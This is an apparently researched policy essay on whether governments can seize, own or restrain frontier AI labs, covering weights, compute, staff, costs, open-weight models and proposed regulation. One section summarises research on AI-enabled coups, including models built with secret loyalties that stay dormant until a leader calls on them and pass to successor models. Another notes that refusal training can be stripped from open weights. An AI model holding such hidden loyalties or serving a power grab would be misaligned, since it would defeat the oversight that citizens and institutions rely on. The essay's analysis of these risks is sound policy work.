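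Almost all of the American evidence comes from one administration in one year, and much of it reflects the personal anger of a few officials. A government with a different view of Anthropic might have quietly cancelled the contract, leaving no court record. The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law is the part most likely to outlast this administration. If that reading stands, any future secretary of war could exclude an AI developer for training its models to refuse military tasks, however good the developer's reasons.

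## Whether a state can take and keep AI capability

If the US government decided to take over a frontier lab, police could be in its offices the same day. How much capability the government gained, and how long it kept it, would depend on whether it could hold the weights, the chips and data centres, the staff, and the ability to build the next model.

### What a state would have to hold

The weights are the easiest part of an AI capability to seize. A frontier model's weights probably fit on a few hard drives, and the company has to keep copies in data centres that officials can enter. The company probably encrypts them, so officials would also need the keys and the software that runs the model, but a court can order employees to hand over both. The government could then run the model without its developer's help.

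A seized model would still refuse whatever its developer had trained it to refuse. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger with several years' technical experience at a frontier lab, imagines a government that obtains Anthropic's newest model, finds that it won't sort intercepted emails, and has to fight the company for a version that will. A government that held the weights could probably avoid that fight. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training.

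But seized weights soon go out of date. jhallard expects competitors to overtake a seized model within about three months, and thinks that within a year it could fall behind what a capable hobbyist can run at home. The second estimate fits a 2025 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

Data centres are just as easy to enter but take longer to put to use. jhallard thinks another lab could take over a seized data centre within weeks if it had the staff, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so the government would mainly be taking the property of cloud companies it also relies on.

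The government cannot seize the staff. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many of the best researchers are rich enough to leave, and the government has too few experts to replace them. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, although the NSA is one of the government's most technically skilled agencies.

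jhallard argues that buying talent is not enough either, because a good team depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. The essay's example is Meta, which hired researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up. That example has since become weaker. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. OpenAI's best released model at the time scored 157.7, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Meta had begun its hiring spree less than a year earlier. A government with enough chips might be able to do the same, though it would have to pay far more than civil servants earn.

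The ability to build the next model is the hardest for a state to keep, because it depends on a lab continuing to work well. jhallard describes three processes that keep a lab at the frontier: users generate training data, revenue and investment pay for more computing power, and better coding models help the staff build new models faster. A government that kept the model for itself would lose most of the users and the revenue.

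In the essay's scenario, a lab starts to decline before the government has seized anything. The government forces the lab to remove a model's refusals, and the staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave. Investors then worry about a takeover, and the lab can no longer raise money for its computing contracts. The government rescues the lab in return for board seats, but the security clearances it requires divide the staff, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

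This thought experiment assumes that the staff object to what the government wants. Many physicists at Los Alamos worked hard for the army because they feared a German bomb, and AI researchers might do the same in a war. The thought experiment also assumes that competitors are free to hire the people who leave.

jhallard offers a further reason for doubt. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives and a large number of AI agents would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor. If automation goes that far, a government might gain more by waiting than by acting now.

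### What the state can shut off

The US government could stop a lab from working much more easily than it could take and keep the lab's capability. A frontier data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so it needs either a large grid connection or its own gas turbines, both of which require permits. Its buildings and cooling equipment are also visible in satellite images.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features. US export rules can still cover chips made abroad with American software or equipment. In 2020 the US government used these rules to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

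Officials can also pressure a lab without closing it. jhallard suggests they could persuade chip suppliers to serve a more cooperative lab first, delay a power project, or slow foreign researchers' visas. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The institute objects that no law or published standard defines cooperation. That vagueness may make the threat more effective, because a company cannot tell how much it can safely refuse.

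These powers are mostly useful for stopping a lab's work, which is enough for a state that only wants to prevent a company from becoming its rival. But cutting off a lab's electricity does not give the army a better model, and delaying a permit in Texas does not slow down a competitor in Beijing. A state that wants the capability for itself also needs the lab to keep working.

### How long exclusive possession would last

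If the US government seized every American frontier lab, it still would not have a monopoly on AI. Chinese companies have published the weights of models that are only months behind the American ones, and nobody can take those weights back. The table gives the main estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's general measure combines many tests into one score, while the other estimates cover only cyber skills.

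| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

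AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3, makes that less certain, although it comes from different tests.

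The real gap between open and closed models may be larger. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed models also tend to be more reliable than open models with similar scores. Comparing release dates also leaves out models that companies have not released. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so its tests probably understate their capabilities slightly.

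A model that is half a year old can still do harm. Developers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes shortly before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. In August the White House's voluntary review of new models did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

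A state-run lab that made no progress for six months would therefore lose most of its lead to models that anyone can download. But a takeover might slow the followers down. Developers can train a model partly on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, but not if the state withdrew the better model from the public. Interconnects also expects Chinese open-weight labs to have trouble raising money, which would make their models weaker three to nine months later.

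Thieves could end exclusive possession sooner. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account for about a year before Google found out. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files did not include a finished model, but an employee with access to a model's weights could do much more damage in much less time.

Moving the weights to a government site would not remove this danger. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a secret NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. A month later North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

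### What a takeover of OpenAI would cost

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November it had settled for $1.25 trillion after AI shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The US defence budget for 2026 was about $1 trillion. The table uses the $1.4 trillion valuation and assumes the government pays the market price.

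| What the government acquires | Price | Equivalent defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | About 17 months |
| 51% of the shares | $714 billion | Between 8 and 9 months |
| 10% of the shares | $140 billion | About 7 weeks |
| 5% of the shares | $70 billion | Less than 4 weeks |
| A right to block certain decisions | Possibly nothing | None |

At the November valuation, the whole company would cost about as much as 15 months of defence spending. The government could not lower that price by announcing a plan to seize the company, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that compensation must ignore any loss of value that the coming seizure causes.

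Buying a majority of the shares would not give the government control of OpenAI. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that a nonprofit with 26% of the stock appoints the whole board. The government could therefore spend $714 billion on shares and still be unable to replace the chief executive.

Porcaro suggests that the government could take control of Anthropic more cheaply by seizing only the special shares held by its founders and its trust. These shares carry valuable control but no claim on profits, so the government would have to pay something for them, but perhaps far less than the company's market value. The other shareholders might have a weak case, since Anthropic warned them that its trust could act against their financial interests. Porcaro admits that a court might be sceptical because the method is novel, and that the engineers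 might leave anyway.

Taking a copy of the weights might cost the government even less, because the company would keep its own copy and its business. The government would probably still owe the company some compensation, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, but no court has had to put a price on a frontier model.

Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) rejects compensation and proposes giving the owners of AI companies "$20 and bus fare". Because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, this would take a constitutional change or a court willing to value the companies at almost nothing.

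On top of the purchase price, a government that took over Anthropic would have to find about $400 billion for computing power, unless enough customers stayed to pay for it. The company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing power over about a decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams.

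Minority stakes cost much less. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* reports that the government paid $11.1 billion for nearly 10% of Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* gives $8.9 billion, which excludes $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received. The same share of OpenAI would cost about twelve times as much. But officials have discussed having AI companies hand over shares voluntarily, and OpenAI reportedly considered offering 5%. A tax payable in shares, like the one Sanders proposed, would also require no public money, according to CNA's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*.

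A government can pay less for the right to block a company's decisions than for any ownership stake. The US government paid nothing for its veto over US Steel because Nippon Steel needed its approval to buy the company. AI companies also need things from the government, including permits and contracts, so officials could ask for a similar right in return. That right would let them stop a model's release or the company's sale, but not make the company build a new model.

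### Governments without a frontier lab

Most governments that use frontier AI could not take over its developer. If a ministry in Nairobi or Warsaw uses Claude, Anthropic, the model's weights and most of the company's staff are beyond that government's reach. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British police could enter the building, but most of the data centres are elsewhere and the parent company is American.

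These governments can regulate what a foreign company sells on their territory. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The EU has more leverage because its market is larger. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or order it to withdraw the model. But regulators cannot make a company stay in their market, and they cannot stop the US government from cutting off the company's foreign customers, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

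Hosting a model locally helps if the government also controls the computers. A data centre near Paris that belongs to an American company is still subject to American orders. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on servers in the customer's building, with no connection to the internet. A foreign government could probably keep using such a system for a while after a dispute with Washington, but it would still need Google for repairs and new versions.

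Open-weight models give these governments the most control. A government can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and AISI notes that the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington's restriction of Fable 5 will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad for this reason.

This independence has limits. The government has to accept a model some months behind the frontier. Being half a year behind hardly matters for filing tax returns or translating documents, but it matters more for defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model. The government also still needs advanced chips, most of which are subject to American export rules. A Chinese model may reflect Chinese government censorship or contain flaws that are very hard to find, and its developer may stop publishing new versions.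 A country with enough money could support a developer of its own, as France does with Mistral, though Mistral's models trail the American ones.

### How a company could resist

The safest way for a company to resist its home state is to go to court, as Anthropic has done, but a ruling can take months and the company may lose. Its staff may be a stronger defence. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for jobs that Microsoft had offered, and he returned within five days. The board had legal control of the company but could not keep it running without its employees.

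The same threat to leave would be weaker against a government. OpenAI's employees could all have gone to Microsoft, but a government that took over the whole industry would leave employees no independent frontier lab in the country to join. It could also offer to protect their shares and pay, and appeal to their patriotism.

A company could instead threaten to publish its weights. Publishing them would permanently deny the state exclusive possession, but it would also destroy much of the company's business and let any criminal obtain a copy. Investors would sue, and the government could arrest the executives if publication broke the law. The threat is therefore hard to believe unless the people making it expect to lose everything anyway.

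Moving abroad has worked for a company with less to move. Pavel Durov left Russia in 2014 after refusing to give data on Ukrainian protesters to the security service. He ran the messaging service Telegram from abroad with a few dozen employees, and Russia's attempt to block it from 2018 to 2020 largely failed. Moving did not protect him from every state, and French police arrested him in 2024.

A frontier lab could send a copy of its weights abroad within hours, but it could not move its data centres. It would need a new site with a very large power supply, and chips that the US government could refuse to license for export. The government could also restrict the export of weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Even if a lab managed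 to relocate, its new host would have the same reasons to want control of it. The Gulf states have the money and energy to host such a lab, but their rulers face fewer legal limits than an American president.

Secrecy is more practical, at least for a time. Officials can see a data centre from space and measure its electricity use, but they can't tell from this what the model inside can do. A lab could keep a new model for its own researchers and say nothing about its abilities. This would be hard to sustain, because hundreds of employees would know about the model and a listed company can't mislead its investors about something so important. According to the Cairo Review, a capability jump that officials learn about too late is among the events most likely to push Washington towards firmer control. A lab that hid such a jump might gain several months to use the model, but it would give the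 government a much stronger reason to intervene.

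## Whether the state should hold it

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks somebody should be able to overrule the head of an AI company. They disagree about who that should be and how to protect the public if that person turned out to be worse than the company's head.

### Elected leaders or executives

Palmer Luckey's company, Anduril, sells autonomous weapons to the US military, so he has a commercial interest in how much say suppliers get, though his argument doesn't depend on it. In a post on X during the Anthropic dispute, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. His example was a ban on targeting innocent civilians, a contract term that sounds harmless but requires somebody to decide who is a civilian, who is innocent, and whether a person who died near a target was also a target. If the supplier decides, it makes wartime decisions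 that voters never authorized it to make, perhaps without seeing the intelligence. Luckey also imagined a president threatening a dictator with a weapon that its maker might switch off, a threat the dictator might well ignore.

Luckey's last example is his best, because a supplier that can withdraw a service in the middle of a war, as SpaceX could in Ukraine, has a real veto. A limit that the army has read before signing is less serious, since the army can reject it, find another supplier or plan around it. But if every capable supplier insisted on the same limit, the army couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers, and a few companies would in effect have made a rule that Luckey thinks elected leaders should make.

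Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, grants part of this. In *Clawed*, his March 2026 essay on the dispute, he accepts that the military has good reason to dislike a contractor's policy limits, and that it can refuse a contract that contains them or cancel one and buy elsewhere. But he thinks it must not try to ruin a company for declining its terms. If it can do that, owners keep their property only as long as officials are satisfied with them, and every firm that sells to the state has reason to be afraid. Ball also warns against assuming that democratic control of AI is the same as government control.

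His point about the rule of law became clearer in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models. According to the company, the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Ball as saying he couldn't tell whether officials were persecuting Anthropic or were just extreme hawks. If officials don't have to give reasons for a restriction, people outside the government can't tell whether it is a punishment or a matter of policy.

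Property rights give way for sufficiently dangerous things, which limits Ball's argument. In 1946 Congress passed a statute making the government the owner of all fissile material in the country, and the government had to pay compensation. If a model became comparably dangerous, its owner's wish to keep it would not settle the matter. Luckey and Ball could both accept a takeover by statute and with compensation, because elected legislators would have decided on it and the owner could still go to court. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" is harder to defend on Luckey's principle, because it came from an appointed official without a vote in Congress.

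### Public ownership and its critics

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, goes much further in his October 2026 essay, where he argues for taking the AI companies into public ownership. He would refuse to compensate their owners, but the idea of public ownership doesn't depend on that.

There is a good case for state ownership. A regulator usually sees only what a company chooses to show, and has to bargain with people who understand the product better. An owner can appoint the managers, read the files and order a training run to stop without first proving that a law requires it. Public ownership could also remove a reason to hurry. Anthropic owes its computing suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade and needs new models to sell in order to pay them, while a public laboratory funded by Congress could wait.

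One objection is that officials, rather than "the public", would run the laboratory. Ackerman knows the danger, having reported on Edward Snowden's documents for the *Guardian*. A president who appointed the managers would command the most capable AI as well as the police and the army. A commission like the one that ran nuclear technology after 1946 would be safer, but only if the president could not dismiss its members at will.

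Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, objects to government control in general. He has long argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out a new technology by default and the law deals with harms as they appear. In a 2023 paper on existential risk, he argued that controlling AI development worldwide would require so much surveillance of computing, and so powerful an authority, that the controls themselves would be a grave danger.

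This is a strong argument against trying to find every copy of an open-weight model. It is a weaker argument against controlling a few American companies, because officials can find a frontier data centre without reading anybody's messages. Dealing with harms as they appear also works best when somebody can repair them afterwards, as when a court orders a company to compensate customers for a faulty product. It works less well for harms such as an epidemic, which a court can't undo.

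The Cato Institute argues that rules for AI companies do nothing to restrain the officials who enforce them. Its main evidence is Emil Michael's recent threat to use export controls against uncooperative companies. Ackerman could accept this and ask Congress to write a strict charter for a public laboratory, but he would still have to explain who would enforce the charter against a government that owned the only frontier models.

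### When a ruler needs fewer people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and their commanders did not drag the legislators out. Within three hours, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

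Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, fear that AI could remove this protection. Their 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, observes that nobody has been able to seize or keep a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to run the ministries, and if enough of them refuse, they can stop him. If AI systems could do most of this work, he would need far fewer people to cooperate.

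They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, and argue that military efficiency requires it. Somebody senior at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally until he called on them. If the models helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people might have sole access to models much better than anyone else's and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

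This affects the whole argument for a state monopoly. Rulers have had a practical reason to care whether people consider them legitimate, because willing citizens need less compulsion. A ruler with an automated army would lose much of that reason. He could keep or even increase his superiority in force after most citizens had stopped believing he had any right to it. Thompson and Smith want to protect the state's superiority over private rivals, but they largely assume that the state will remain worth protecting.

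Private control carries a similar danger, because a chief executive with exclusive access to decisive AI could attempt the same thing. If the army used a model with a secret loyalty, that loyalty would remain even after the army took over the company. Employees can now overrule a company's leaders by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did to its board in 2023, but that threat would be less effective if AI agents did most of the research. In September 2026, Sam Altman warned of disaster if people lost control to AI systems or if a single person or company gained too much power through them, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

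The danger is still a forecast, because no army in December 2026 could replace most of its soldiers with machines. Long before AI, rulers also looked for forces that would obey them against everyone else. AI might even make coups harder, since a system that refused unlawful orders every time would obstruct one more reliably than a conscript who might obey out of fear.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping with coups, in the instructions that shape a model's behaviour and in the terms of government contracts. They also want independent teams to test models for secret loyalties, and armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. They advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

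This advice conflicts with a policy of "all lawful uses", because a leader seizing power will normally claim to be acting lawfully. Yoon, for example, cited his constitutional powers. Luckey could reply that a ban on coups raises the same difficulty as a ban on targeting civilians, since somebody has to decide which orders count. But soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and Congress could write an equivalent duty for military AI in advance, so that it does not depend on one company's terms. Amodei proposed something in this direction in a June 2026 essay, in which, according to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he called for limits on domestic autonomous weapons, restrictions on data brokers and safeguards on the government's own use of AI.

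### What the companies asked for in November

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay asking for limits on their industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly report serious incidents.
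2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The law would regulate the pace of progress at the frontier.

As part of the testing, the government could block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes this as a power to halt development temporarily.

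Amodei can consistently want the government to have the power to stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model but not the power to make it build surveillance tools, because an agency doesn't need the second power to use the first. His request looks inconsistent because Anthropic had spent much of the year in court against the government, and Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) concludes that he has a short memory.

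Reason's better argument is that officials with the power to forbid can also use it to punish. It cites the June order as an example, and points out that Amodei doesn't define an unacceptable risk. He does ask for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary, secretive decisions. His June proposal was more specific. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that the proposal limited the power to cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. The proposal also called for guarantees against political favouritism.

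However, the government didn't need Amodei's law to restrict his models in June. It used export controls, which already give officials wide discretion. *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation*, a post on the blog Programmable Mutter, argues that the useful question is how much discretion each kind of regulation allows, not whether to regulate. It cites Alondra Nelson's argument in *Science* that the Trump administration rearranged AI regulation, "often by caprice", rather than deregulating. On this view, a statute with defined risks, written reasons and a right of appeal could leave AI companies better protected than they are now. But Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls for the same purpose, or officials could keep using them to avoid the new procedure.

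In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project supports the blocking power. He sees "many huge problems" with it but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He considers the waiting period too short. In his group's model, which he stresses is very uncertain, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

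*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay signed by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

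The OpenAI essay doesn't say who would stop a company that ignored the limits. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* notes that the essay proposes neither a new law nor mandatory government controls, and relies on common standards and coordination between developers. But a developer that thinks it is winning has the most to gain from staying out. OpenAI also wants many companies to succeed rather than one winner, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also means that every company loses more by being cautious. Amodei argues that only a law can bind everyone, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

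### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Risk assessments and evaluators are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can absorb, but small companies and the many businesses that adapt small models for their own use can't.

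In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject, Amodei (2026) lists this charge among those Anthropic has faced for calling for regulation. One reply is that he proposes rules for frontier companies, so most small businesses would presumably be exempt. VandeHei and Allen report a second reply, from safety advocates, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. These replies conflict, because exempting small models would leave that danger unaddressed, while covering them would impose the costs Sacks complains about.

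The plan's details are better evidence about its motive. An established company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a single federal rule that overrode state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei asks for neither. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states are free to exceed, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability. The plan could still favour large companies, whatever Amodei intended. Congress could reduce that effect by paying for the evaluators itself and applying the rules only to models above a high capability threshold.

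Companies might also capture the evaluators. According to Reason, the non-profit METR has significant ties to Anthropic. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had seen the evidence, but the public could not check its conclusions. Zvi adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He doubts that tests and audits will achieve much unless somebody can act on the results.

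### Who can stop whom

Ben Thompson would rather spread AI widely through open-weight models, which protects people who trust neither companies nor governments with it. But having a copy of a model doesn't give everyone equal power. Whoever has the most chips can run the most copies and train the next model, so a government or a large cloud company would still be far ahead of a citizen with a laptop. Thompson also hopes that defenders with good models will cope with attackers. This is plausible for a bank, but much less so for a small hospital that takes months to install a security update.

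The table compares diffusion with three other arrangements. Under licensing, private companies own the models and an agency decides which ones they may train or release. Under public ownership, the state owns the companies and runs the models. Under divided control, several private companies hold the models, and the law limits what both the government and the companies may do with them. Independent evaluators inspect both, and the armed forces buy from more than one supplier.

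| Arrangement | Who can stop a reckless developer | Who can stop an abusive government | Who can stop a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The agency | Courts, the legislature and voters; companies that refuse to help, if they dare | The company, on computers it controls |
| Public ownership | The government, which is also the developer | Courts, the legislature and voters | The government |
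| Divided control | The agency, prompted by evaluators if necessary | Courts, the legislature and voters; evaluators who report abuses; suppliers with a legal right to refuse | The company, on computers it controls |
| Diffusion | Nobody, once the weights are public | Courts, the legislature and voters; to a small extent, people with their own copies | Nobody directly, though others can defend themselves |

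Public ownership gives the government the most direct control over development, but it also removes the outsiders who could refuse to take part in an abuse. Licensing keeps those outsiders, though they may not feel free to refuse. An official who can withhold a company's licence can hint that the licence depends on helping the army, and the company may never be able to prove that the official made the threat.

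Divided control offers the best protection against the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, because a plotter would need the help of several institutions, any of which could refuse. The drawbacks are that several companies have to guard their weights from thieves instead of one, and that a government at war might wait weeks for a decision it needs the same day. Divided control also works only if the institutions are independent of one another. They are independent mainly in name if a president appoints the agency's head, buys the models and blacklists suppliers that refuse.

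None of these arrangements gives a country power over a developer abroad. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research at once to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement, then resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Without such an agreement, a government that thought it was losing the race would have an excuse to suspend the checks on its own power.
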